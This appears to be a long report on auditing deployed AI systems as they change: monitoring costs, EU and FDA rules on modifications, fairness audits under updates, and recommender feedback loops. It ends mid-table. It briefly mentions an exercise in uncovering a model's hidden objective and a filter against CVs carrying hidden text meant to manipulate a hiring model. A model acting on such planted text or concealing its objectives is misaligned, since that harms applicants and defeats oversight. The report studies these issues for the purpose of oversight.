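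Even with a standard in force, an auditor needs a method that works on live systems. Participants told NIST that it was often unclear what to monitor and how. To find out whether the video platform's November recommender still meets its limit of 1 harmful video in 100, someone has to judge which of the recommended videos are harmful. Rao and colleagues report that these reference answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. The auditor also needs a baseline and a threshold for how much change from it counts as a problem.

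Parts of this gap may be smaller than they look. One paper in the NIST review suggests that useful monitoring methods already exist in research that uses different terms for them. If so, auditors should be able to find and adapt these methods more quickly than they could invent new ones.

The information an auditor needs is also spread across companies. A developer knows how it trained a model but may not know what its customers use it for, and those customers usually can't see the training data. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to the training data, and the team without that access failed.

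Commercial secrecy is only one reason auditors have limited access to data. Logs of how people use a system may also contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Lawmakers can require some access, as the Digital Services Act does by obliging platforms to give their auditors relevant data and access to their premises. This makes the yearly audit better informed but doesn't make audits more frequent.

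The last cause is money. A test before launch is a single expense with a deadline, while monitoring costs money for as long as the system is in use. The video platform gives an idea of the difference. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the share of harmful recommendations to within 0.2 in 100, with 95% confidence, and the true share is about 0.6 in 100. The standard formula for the sample size is

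n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected share (0.006) and m is the margin of error (0.002). The answer is about 5,700 randomly chosen recommendations, each of which a person has to check. To do the same for all 52 versions in a year, reviewers would have to check almost 300,000.

Participants in the NIST workshops described similar pressures. Companies may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and suppliers have little reason to build it unless customers will pay for it. One participant complained that an organisation could take months to approve a study, even one exempt from the full rules on research with human subjects. Another said that outside evaluations are often one-off. These remarks make the explanation plausible, but the study has no figures on what companies spend before and after launch.

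### Is enforcement all that is missing?

Some people doubt that new rules or standards are needed. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools for checking that banks' AI systems operate safely. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an American Banker commentary, argues that banks' general duties to manage risk still cover generative AI, regardless of what the footnote in the April guidance leaves out.

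The same argument applies outside banking. Article 72 already requires lifelong monitoring, and Article 34 requires a fresh assessment before a critical change. On this view, the authorities should enforce the existing law before anyone adds to it. More standards could even help a company that wants to delay, because it could say it was waiting for the final text.

New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 is good evidence for this position. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The law was clear enough about what employers had to publish, but the city had not looked hard enough.

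An authority can only enforce a duty if it can tell when a company has failed to meet it. New York City's Local Law 144 defines a calculation and a deadline, while Article 72 of the EU AI Act defines neither. An inspector could check that a provider has a monitoring plan and collects the data described in it. But if the provider of a hiring system tracks average accuracy every month and never compares results for men and women, the inspector has no agreed list of measurements with which to show that the monitoring is inadequate.

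The AI Act originally required the Commission to produce a binding template for post-market monitoring plans by February 2026. The Commission later proposed amending the Act to replace the template with guidance, which would give providers more freedom but leave inspectors with less to enforce.

The objection is right about Local Law 144 but much weaker for Article 72. It also doesn't explain the lack of checks between audits. Even if Local Law 144 were perfectly enforced, an employer could use a tool for most of a year without a new audit after its supplier had replaced the model inside it.

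### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, a permanent body of developers, auditors, regulators and members of the public that would keep revising audit rules as systems change. They want audits to cover how a company develops and monitors its systems, how it is governed and whether its staff take safety seriously, as well as what the finished model does. The board would add stricter requirements for particular uses. For instance, a model that designs dental implants would face a tougher audit than one that designs objects for online games.

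The board would rely mainly on principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, and add detailed rules where needed. Manheim and colleagues expect principles to stay useful longer than detailed rules. They also warn that a fixed numerical limit on bias would encourage companies to stay just under it.

The paper supports the idea with examples from other industries. In accounting, the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) regularly issues guidance when new questions arise. In aviation, the US regulator's safety assessments include what employees think of their company's safety culture. Findings about culture or procedures should stay valid longer than test results for a single model version, so the aviation example is useful for AI systems that change every week.

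The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a closer model for an AI audit board than FASB, which Manheim and colleagues credit with requiring auditors to report misrepresentation. FASB writes the accounting rules for companies, while the Oversight Board sets the standards for auditors of US listed companies, inspects those auditors and can punish them. Congress created the board in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, and it works because the law gives it power over auditors.

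A permanent board can still be slow. In 2002, FASB and its international counterpart began a joint project on how companies should report revenue, and they published the new standard in 2014. FASB can answer narrower questions much faster, and an AI board would have to work mostly on questions of that kind.

An aircraft maker needs approval for significant changes to a certified design, so inspectors can tell which design they are examining. The video platform changes its recommender every week without outside approval. An AI board could fairly easily adopt aviation's interest in safety culture, but adopting its control over changes would slow the retraining that keeps a recommender up to date.

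The proposal is also unclear about how much power the board should have. In one place, Manheim and colleagues write that audits should establish facts and leave requirements to regulators and lawmakers. Elsewhere, they want standards bodies to define tests that a model must pass before its developer may continue work on it or release it. A body that can stop a release is in effect a regulator and would need legal authority.

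They leave the board's structure and funding to the organisations that would set it up, and accept that the board alone would not prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that oversees it. The risk seems considerable here, because developers would sit on the board and hold much of the information it needs.

Such a board could help most with slow standards and missing methods. For example, it could publish an agreed set of measurements for hiring tools and revise it every few months. It would help less with access to data unless a law compelled companies to cooperate, and someone would still have to pay for the monitoring.

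### The case for fixed intervals

A yearly deadline is a poor fit for a system that changes every week, but it has advantages. An employer can budget for one audit a year and book the auditor in advance. A city official with no technical training can check the date on a published summary. If every employer calculates the same ratios over a similar period, researchers and job applicants can compare the results.

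Rules triggered by events are harder to enforce because somebody has to decide whether an event has occurred. A company that must pay for a new audit after every major update has a reason to call its updates minor. The new bank guidance carries a similar risk. Banks may be able to skip pointless yearly reviews of stable credit models, but they can also find reasons to delay reviewing troublesome ones.

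Fixed audit deadlines have their own loopholes, since a company can schedule the audit just before or just after a large update. The same deadline also applies to a model that never changes and one that changes every week, so audits are likely to be too frequent for some systems and too rare for others.

Audits can take place on fixed dates as a minimum, with extra checks when something important changes. Articles 34 and 37 of the Digital Services Act already combine the two in a limited way. Additional scheduled checks can also help, even if they don't cover every version. If reviewers checked 5,700 recommendations every quarter, the video platform would need about 23,000 human judgements a year instead of almost 300,000. The platform could still miss a problem that lasted a few weeks, but it would almost certainly detect a lasting rise from 0.6 to 3 in 100 at the next quarterly check.

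## Which updates leave an audit result standing

Doing an extra check after each important change requires a way to tell which changes are important. Regulators mostly ask whether the updated system still counts as the one that passed the assessment. Some computer scientists instead check whether the property the auditor measured has changed, such as the gap between men's and women's chances of an interview. The two approaches can disagree, because a hiring tool may legally remain the same system even if that gap doubles, or count as a new system even if the gap stays the same.

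### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (usually the company that sells it under its own name) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission's online text of *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. That text does not yet include the 2026 amendments to the article, so a provider should also check the Official Journal.

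Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after market entry that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Unless the provider planned for these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. The retailer then becomes the provider of a new high-risk system and must have it assessed. The Act does not appear to oblige the retailer to tell the original provider.

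Smaller updates are harder to classify. Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance. The European Commission's online text of Recital 128, which explains the rule, includes changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Neither text makes clear whether an improvement counts. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, has a more concrete test, which Schnurr explains is whether the change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The guide also allows a company to skip tests on aspects the change did not affect, so a new assessment may cost less than the first.

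The definition works badly for general-purpose AI such as chatbots, which have no initial conformity assessment to compare an update with. If a company builds a recruiting tool on a chatbot, the new purpose makes that company the provider of a high-risk system. The outcome is less clear when HR staff merely start using the office chatbot to compare candidates.

#### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) exempts some changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch. Changes to the system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

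Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which may not cover engineers retraining a model every month. But that retraining may not need the exemption, because Article 3(23) already leaves out changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment.

Both rules give providers a reason to plan broadly. Schnurr points out that the scope of the first assessment determines how much reassessment comes later, and for whom. A broad plan should require more testing at the start, since later changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. How much more depends on who checks the plan. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of hiring tools carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body. According to a guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI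 supervisory agency, the provider checks its own quality management, its technical documentation and whether its development process matches that documentation. So the company that writes the change plan also approves it and decides whether a later update fits.

Guidance could narrow that discretion. In June 2026, when Schnurr's paper appeared, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines list changes that do and do not qualify, as existing guidance on medical software does. On 27 July, the Commission announced non-binding advice on a nearly identical term in its cybersecurity law (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). In an earlier draft, the question was whether an update introduces risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. AI providers could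 use the same method, but the cybersecurity rules do not specify how much a hiring tool's error rate may rise.

It can even be unclear when a change takes effect. Companies often test a new version on a random selection of users. Schnurr explains that a regulator could treat such a trial as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. For a high-risk system, treating it as deployment could require a new assessment before the company has decided whether to keep the update.

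### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed procedure for approving changes in advance. Normally, a manufacturer must file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission.

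The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

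Suppose a manufacturer sells software that detects signs of stroke on brain scans, and plans to retrain the model so that it also works with a new brand of scanner. The protocol requires testing on scans not used in training, and the new version must find at least 90% of strokes in every age group. The manufacturer can release the retrained model under the plan if it finds 92% in each group, but not if it finds only 87% among patients over 80. A version that also detects tumours would need a separate submission, however well it performed, because the plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

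This is stricter than the EU procedure for hiring tools, because the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it. The impact assessment also covers the combined effect of many small changes, which Article 43(4) does not mention. But a plan protects only the properties it sets a test for. If the manufacturer in this example never compares men with women, an update could meet every target and still make the device worse at finding strokes in women.

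### Updates that keep the audited value

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, start from the measured property instead of the system's identity. They mainly study statistical parity, the difference between two groups' chances of a positive decision:

μ(f, D) = | P(f(x) = 1, given that x is in group 0) − P(f(x) = 1, given that x is in group 1) |

Here f is the model, D is the population it is applied to, x is a person in D, and 1 stands for a positive decision, such as an interview. If a tool shortlists 30% of women and 40% of men, μ is 0.10, a gap of 10 percentage points. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a tool that shortlists 40% of women and 30% of men gets the same value.

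The owner of the model tells the auditor what kinds of model might replace it. Ajarra and Basu call this set of allowed updates the strategic class. For instance, a company that uses a simple scoring formula might want to switch to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The auditor needs to know what the current model decides for a random sample of people, but not how it works.

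The prospect class is the subset of allowed updates that keep the audited value, within a tolerance ε:

prospect class = all f in the strategic class with | μ(f) − μ(f\*) | ≤ ε

The model f\* is the allowed update whose gap comes closest to the current model's. Suppose the current gap is 0.10, the tolerance is 0.01 and at least one allowed model has a gap of exactly 0.10. The prospect class then contains every allowed model with a gap between 0.09 and 0.11. The owner could switch to any of them and the old figure would still be accurate to within 0.01, provided the population stays the same.

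The auditor looks for one model that keeps the gap in weak auditing, and for all such models in strong auditing. A strong audit must be correct, meaning that every model the auditor approves keeps the gap, and complete, meaning that the auditor approves every model that keeps it. Both kinds of audit allow a small probability of failure, δ. A weak audit is enough for an owner who needs one acceptable replacement, but an owner who wants to see all the acceptable models needs a strong audit.

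Yan and Zhang (2022) had proposed a much stricter condition. As Ajarra and Basu describe it, the owner must not change the model's decisions on a set of test cases that together contain enough information to reconstruct the model. With high probability, an owner who complies can hardly change the model at all. This would rule out most useful retraining, but an inspector could check compliance by sending the same cases again. It is harder to verify that a model belongs to a prospect class, because thousands of individual decisions may change while the gap stays the same.

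#### The same gap, different people

Consider eight applicants, four of them qualified. The audited tool shortlists exactly those four, and the provider is considering two updates.

| Applicant | Qualified | Audited tool | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Shortlisted | – | Shortlisted |
| Bea | No | – | Shortlisted | Shortlisted |
| Cleo | No | – | – | Shortlisted |
| Dina | No | – | – | – |
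| Emil | Yes | Shortlisted | – | Shortlisted |
| Finn | Yes | Shortlisted | Shortlisted | – |
| Gus | Yes | Shortlisted | Shortlisted | – |
| Hal | No | – | Shortlisted | – |

The audited tool shortlists one of four women and three of four men, so its parity gap is |0.25 − 0.75| = 0.50. Update A has the same gap, but it shortlists Bea instead of Ana and Hal instead of Emil, which lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. Ana was the only qualified woman, so the tool now shortlists none of the qualified women and two of the three qualified men. Under a fairness standard that compares only qualified applicants, the gap has grown from zero to 67 percentage points.

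Update B shortlists three women and one man. Its parity gap is again 0.50, but the update now favours women. A New York City bias audit would show the reversal, because employers publish a ratio for each group. Ajarra and Basu's formula would not, so an auditor who uses it should report the two rates as well as the gap.

#### How much data advance approval takes

For a finite list of N allowed models, Ajarra and Basu show that the number of decisions sufficient for a weak audit is of the order of

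(18 / ε²) × ln(8N / δ)

With 1,000 models, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 86,000 decisions. A million models would need about 136,000, so a longer list of models raises the number fairly little. Halving the tolerance quadruples it.

The auditor needs this much data because, with enough candidate models, some will match the audited gap in a small sample by luck. Measuring one finished model takes much less data. If it shortlists about 30% of women and 40% of men, roughly 700 decisions for each group are enough to estimate the gap to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Repeating that every week for a year would take about 72,000 decisions. The comparison is rough because Ajarra and Basu's formula is a worst-case guarantee, but it suggests that advance approval mainly makes sense for owners who update often or who cannot risk releasing a bad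 version.

Many classes of model are infinite, so their flexibility cannot be measured by counting models. Statisticians instead use the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the models in a class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into "accept" and "reject" have a VC dimension of 3. They can produce all eight patterns of decisions for three points that do not lie on one line, but they cannot produce all 16 patterns for any set of four points.

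The SP dimension, which Ajarra and Basu introduce, counts two patterns separately only if they differ in how they treat the two groups. Suppose two of the three points are women and one is a man. Accepting only the first woman produces the same gap as accepting only the second. The eight patterns produce five gaps, counting the sign: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their formula also counts five patterns, so the SP dimension is log₂ 5, or about 2.3.

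They show that a weak audit is possible exactly when the SP dimension is finite, and that the data required is at least proportional to SP/ε². The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, so by this measure auditing parity is no harder than learning to predict the model's decisions. But the saving may be small, as with 2.3 against 3, and the two tasks need the same amount of data up to constant factors. The sample must also contain enough people from each group. If only 10% come from one group, the upper bound is 2.8 times as high as with an even split.

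A class with an infinite VC dimension cannot be audited in this way. Real neural networks have a finite number of parameters, but auditing them may still be impractical. An SP dimension of one million would require roughly 400 million decisions at a tolerance of 0.05. Ajarra and Basu suggest large language models as a future use of their method but do not test any.

#### The experiments

Ajarra and Basu tried the method on the COMPAS data, comparing white and non-white defendants, and on student performance data, comparing female and male students. The audited model was a logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, and the planned replacement was either a basic neural network or a random forest. Searching every possible model of either type was impractical, so they drew a fixed number from each.

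As the sample of decisions grew, the estimated share of models that keep the gap approached the true share. At 1,000 decisions, the error was at most half a percentage point. The estimate of the gap itself was less accurate. Ajarra and Basu write that its error stayed below their tolerance of 0.005, but their table for 1,000 decisions gives errors of 0.0233 for COMPAS and 0.0082 for the students.

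The printed formula for the share also counts models whose own gap is at most ε, but this tests whether an update keeps the audited gap only if that gap is close to zero. If the experiments used that formula, they counted nearly fair models rather than models whose gap matches the audited model's. The experiments also used no real updates and kept the population fixed. They make the approach plausible for small models, but an auditor could not yet rely on it to approve a commercial system.

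### Keeping the rules recognisable

Another way to protect an audit is to change as little of the model as possible. *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees* (Simmons, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to decision trees, which make decisions through a series of yes-or-no rules that a person can read. A clinician might approve such a tree before a hospital uses it to prioritise patients. Ordinary retraining can produce an entirely new tree, which the clinician then has to review from the beginning.

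Their Keep-Regrow method chooses the updated tree with the lowest total penalty:

penalty = number of errors + α × size of the tree + β × number of changed nodes

Each node in the tree is a rule or a final decision. If the method changes a rule, every node below it also counts as changed, because different people may now reach those nodes. At each node, the method either keeps the old rule or grows a new branch, whichever gives the lower penalty. A very high β preserves the whole old tree, while a low β lets the method build a new one. Even at β = 0, the method keeps old branches that are as accurate on the training data as new ones, which saves some audit work without reducing that accuracy.

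Simmons and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, updating the trees in batches of 1,000 examples and measuring accuracy on a further 100,000. With β = 1, the trees stayed closer to their predecessors than fully retrained trees did, and lost only a fraction of a percent in accuracy. The tasks included recognising poker hands and types of forest, and none involved decisions about people. The researchers also did not measure how much time a human auditor would save.

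A short list of changed rules shows an auditor where to look, but even a few changes can affect many people. A single new rule near the top of the tree could redirect half the patients. The method also requires a model that people can read, which excludes most recommenders and language models.

### Five hard cases

All five cases concern a hiring tool in the EU. In January, an auditor found that it shortlisted 30% of women and 40% of men, a gap of 10 percentage points. The auditor considers this finding still true as long as the gap is between 5 and 15 points. The video platform from the running example is less suitable here because ordinary video recommendation is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses.

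#### Weekly retraining with an unchanged pipeline

Every Sunday, the provider retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, using the same code and settings. If the initial assessment covered this retraining and each new version stays within the limits set there, the provider does not need a new assessment. It is unclear whether the provider needs one if the initial assessment did not cover the retraining. Schnurr acknowledges that retraining on the same kind of data can shift performance between demographic groups, but recommends that routine changes generally not require a new assessment. The think tank that published the paper received support for the series from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from that reading.

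The gap can change even if the pipeline stays the same. If each retraining widened it by 0.2 points, no version would look very different from the last, but the January finding would become false in the 26th week and the gap would exceed 20 points after a year. An auditor therefore has to compare each version's gap with the audited value, not just with the previous version's gap. Schnurr proposes a similar legal safeguard, which would periodically check whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

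#### A new safety filter on unchanged weights

The provider adds a filter that rejects CVs containing hidden text meant to manipulate the model. The model's trained parameters (weights) stay the same, but the change may still matter legally because the AI Act regulates the whole system. Schnurr lists changes to filters among those that can alter a system's risks. A filter that only stops manipulation would probably count as maintenance, but one that also blocks many honest applicants might not.

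An auditor has to measure the gap across the filter and the model as one system. Suppose the filter misreads a CV template that is popular with men, and wrongly rejects one in ten of the men who would have made the shortlist but none of the women. The men's rate falls from 40% to 36%, and the gap shrinks to 6 points. The January finding still holds and the tool looks fairer, although some men have lost an interview because the filter misread their template.

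#### A moved decision threshold

The employer's HR department uses a setting supplied by the provider to lower the score needed for the shortlist from 70 to 60. This is ordinary use if the provider assessed the tool over that range. If it did not, and the change affects compliance, the employer could become the provider of a new high-risk system. Schnurr treats this as an open case that guidelines should settle.

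If 50% of women and 52% of men now score at least 60, the gap has narrowed to 2 points and the January finding is out of date.

This change is well suited to advance approval. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible thresholds, and an auditor can calculate the gap at each of them from one set of scored applicants. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, about 3,500 women and 3,500 men are enough to estimate all the gaps to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Ajarra and Basu's general formula would require about 70,000 decisions, because it doesn't take into account that the thresholds form a single scale. The auditor could then publish the range of thresholds for which the January result holds.

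#### A name redirected to a successor

The tool relies on a language model rented from a supplier, and the supplier redirects that model's name to a newer model, a case of product drift. The tool's system now contains a different model, although its provider has changed nothing. Article 3(23) covers a change to the system and does not require the provider to make the change, so a redirect could well be a substantial modification.

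Schnurr concludes that when a provider installs a new model itself, the audit result's validity depends on whether the initial assessment allowed for the replacement. A plan to "always use the supplier's latest model" would be a weak defence, since nobody could have tested a model that did not yet exist. The provider may also learn of the change late, because the Act sets out few procedures for companies to notify each other.

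Ajarra and Basu's method is hard to apply here before the redirect, because the supplier would have to disclose which successors it might offer. After the redirect, the provider can measure the new gap directly. Whether the gap has grown may still depend on the choice of unit, as it did in Facchini's venture-screening experiments.

#### Different users and an untouched system

The tool shortlists every applicant with at least five years' experience. In January, it shortlists 30% of women and 40% of men. In spring, a large local employer closes, and many of its former staff apply for jobs. By June, nobody has changed the tool, but it shortlists 20% of women and 45% of men, so the gap has grown from 10 to 25 points.

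Nobody has changed the system, so there has been no substantial modification. The provider must still monitor it under Article 72, but this does not automatically lead to a new assessment. In Ajarra and Basu's formula, the gap depends on the population D as well as on the model f, so the January finding is false. Their prospect class would not have helped, because it assumes that D stays the same. They define a separate property, learning stability, which compares a model's error rate in an old and a new population.

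An AI system's users can include other AI systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The provider of the first system retrains it under a plan agreed in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores with a slightly different meaning and may perform worse, although its own software hasn't changed. The hospital's patients face a new risk, even though it's possible that neither provider has made a substantial modification.

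### When the law is stricter than the measurement

In the case of the changed applicants, the law allowed an old assessment to stand after the audited gap had moved. Under Recital 128, a provider may also need a new assessment when every applicant gets the same decision as before, for example after moving the hiring tool to a new operating system. Parity, accuracy and every other property of the decisions would be unchanged. A new assessment can still be reasonable, because the high-risk requirements also cover matters such as cybersecurity, which a comparison of decisions would not test.

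The retailer that started using its tool for promotions is another example. Even if the gap were the same among employees as among applicants, the tool would have a new purpose and affect different people. Human oversight that worked for applications from strangers might fail when a manager reviews scores for their own team.

An auditor can protect more of the original result by requiring an update to preserve several properties, but has to test them together. If 10% of the allowed models preserve the parity gap and 10% preserve the accuracy, the share that preserves both could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Each added property can leave the owner with fewer models to choose from. Requiring every individual decision to stay the same would come close to Yan and Zhang's condition, and the owner could hardly update the model.

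A provider therefore has to choose which properties matter and how far each may move. It could record those choices in the change plan that EU or US law already allows, along with the permitted kinds of update and a test for every new version. The hiring tool's plan might allow weekly retraining as long as the parity gap, the accuracy and the gap among qualified applicants all stayed within 5 points of their January values. Regulators could then check each update against these limits instead of arguing over whether it was routine. The plan would also need a schedule for repeating the measurements even without an update, because the applicants can change at any time.

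## How recommender systems and their users change each other

The hiring tool's applicants changed because a local employer closed, which had nothing to do with the tool. A recommender system can itself cause such changes through its feedback loop with users.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a 15-year-old opens the video platform from the running example. The recommender scores thousands of videos by how likely she is to watch them and shows her the top 20. She watches one about baking for six minutes and skips the rest. The platform logs what it showed her and what she watched. On Sunday, engineers retrain the model on the week's logs from all viewers, and on Monday the new version puts more baking videos near the top of her screen. A recommender built on a language model can go through the same steps.

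A platform's logs are a biased record of a user's tastes, because she can only watch what the platform shows her. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this exposure bias. A related problem, position bias, arises because people pay more attention to the top of a list, whatever is there. Suppose half the people who are shown either of two videos watch it. If the platform shows one video to 900 people and the other to 100, the logs contain 450 views of the first and 50 of the second. Engineers can correct for this unequal exposure by dividing each video's views by the number of times it appeared, but they can't do this for a video that the platform never showed.

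Biased logs can lead a recommender to concentrate on popular items. If the model treats those 450 views as a sign of quality, it shows the first video to even more people, and the gap widens although nobody's taste has changed. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) points out, however, that a good item may deserve its larger audience. It is hard to tell how much of an item's popularity comes from its quality and how much from the recommender.

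The girl's own preferences may change too. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, in which x is a person's interest in a topic, from 0 to 1, and r is the position of the recommended content on the same scale:

new x = (1 − α) × x + α × r

The recommender shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. If α is 0.1, two viewers who start at 0.52 and 0.48 are at about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten recommendations. This result follows directly from the assumption that people move towards whatever they see, which experiments would need to test.

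An auditor needs to distinguish these effects because they have different remedies. A platform can reduce the bias in its logs by showing some videos at random, and it can reduce concentration by changing how it ranks videos. Neither remedy necessarily restores viewers' earlier tastes.

### Retraining as a repeated calculation

A prediction is "performative" if it influences the outcome being predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

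Machine learning theory usually treats the data as coming from a fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the model in use. A different model therefore produces different data. Retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss (a measure of error) on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), for data z from D(θₜ)

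Here ℓ is the loss, and t counts the rounds of retraining. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity (ε):** the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit.
- **Curvature (γ):** how steeply the loss must rise, at a minimum, as the parameters move away from their best values.
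- **Smoothness (β):** the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. After k rounds, the remaining distance to that model is at most

(εβ/γ)ᵏ × the initial distance

When curvature is high, a small shift in the data moves the best model only a little. If the data also change only slightly in response to the model, each correction is smaller than the one before.

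#### A model with one number

Suppose the platform predicts how many hours of baking videos its viewers watch per week. Without recommendations, they would watch 1 hour on average. The higher the prediction, the more baking videos the platform shows, and each predicted hour adds half an hour of viewing:

average hours watched = 1 + 0.5 × prediction

If the loss is squared error, the best single prediction is the average of the data, so each retraining sets the new prediction to the average number of hours viewers watched under the old one. Engineers fit the first model to data from before the recommender existed, so it predicts 1 hour. Viewers then watch 1.5 hours, the second model predicts 1.5, and they watch 1.75.

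The table compares this with a platform on which each predicted hour adds 1.2 hours of viewing.

| Model | Prediction, effect 0.5 | Hours watched | Prediction, effect 1.2 | Hours watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.2 | 3.64 |
| Third | 1.75 | 1.875 | 3.64 | 5.37 |
| Fourth | 1.875 | 1.94 | 5.37 | 7.44 |

With an effect of 0.5, the predictions approach 2, and each retraining halves the remaining distance. With an effect of 1.2, they grow without limit. This matches the theorem, because γ and β are equal for the squared error, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. With real viewers, the growth would eventually stop because they would run out of time or get bored.

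An auditor who tested the first model before launch would have found no average error on either platform, because the model predicted 1 hour of viewing and the data showed 1 hour. The auditor could have distinguished the platforms from the first week of use, when viewing was 1.5 hours on one and 2.2 hours on the other.

A later audit could also mislead. Once the first platform's predictions have settled at 2, an auditor again finds no average error, but viewers now watch twice as much baking as they would without recommendations. If the videos were about extreme dieting, two accuracy audits could both find no average error and miss the doubling. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work in the field, compares stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict them.

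#### When retraining settles on a bad model, or on none

Retraining can settle on a model that is far from the best. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable model and the best one lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. This distance is small if the data react weakly to the model, but it can also be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all, when each model is measured on the data it produces. If ε is between γ/2β and γ/β, retraining reliably converges to this worst model, so convergence is not, in general, evidence of quality.

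A platform could also look for the model with the lowest loss after people have reacted to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that it can do this both by learning what people do and by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose that a group's click rate on a video is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. Retraining settles at a prediction of 62.5%, which exactly matches the resulting click rate. But the loss is lowest at a prediction of about 66.7%, even though the click rate is then only 63.3%. The overestimate pushes the click rate further from 50%, which makes clicks easier to predict and reduces the loss by more than the error adds.

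Retraining can fail to settle on one model, and Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which it alternates between two forever. A traffic app could do something similar. If it predicts that a road will be clear, drivers fill the road, so the retrained app predicts a jam and drivers stay away. An auditor who checked only after every second retraining would find the same model each time and might conclude that nothing was changing.

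In practice, a model affects only some of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can then converge under a weaker condition, ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share of the data that the model does not affect. If half of the viewing in the 1.2 example stays at 1 hour regardless of recommendations, the overall average is 1 + 0.6 × prediction, and retraining settles at 2.5 hours. Events outside the platform can still change the stable prediction. If a television show raises the unaffected half from 1 hour to 3, the stable prediction doubles to 5 hours.

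Auditors can't use these results to certify a commercial recommender. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three conditions fails, and the large neural networks behind many recommenders don't generally meet the curvature condition. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, as if users had no memory.

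### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Outside researchers can rarely experiment on a platform for long, so many simulate the feedback loop instead. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used the purchases of 2,191 real Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories as its starting point. The simulated customers bought as much each day as the real ones had. For each purchase, a customer had a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, of choosing from the recommender's list of 20 items, and otherwise chose independently. The researchers compared seven regularly retrained recommenders over 24 simulated months and ran each setting three times.

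They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly over the items and close to 1 if nearly all go to one item. They measured the similarity between two customers by dividing the number of items both had bought by the number that either had bought. The two recommenders that differed most were LightGCN, which learns from a network of customers and items, and NeuMF, a neural network that was the most accurate of the seven.

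| Change from no adoption to full adoption | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
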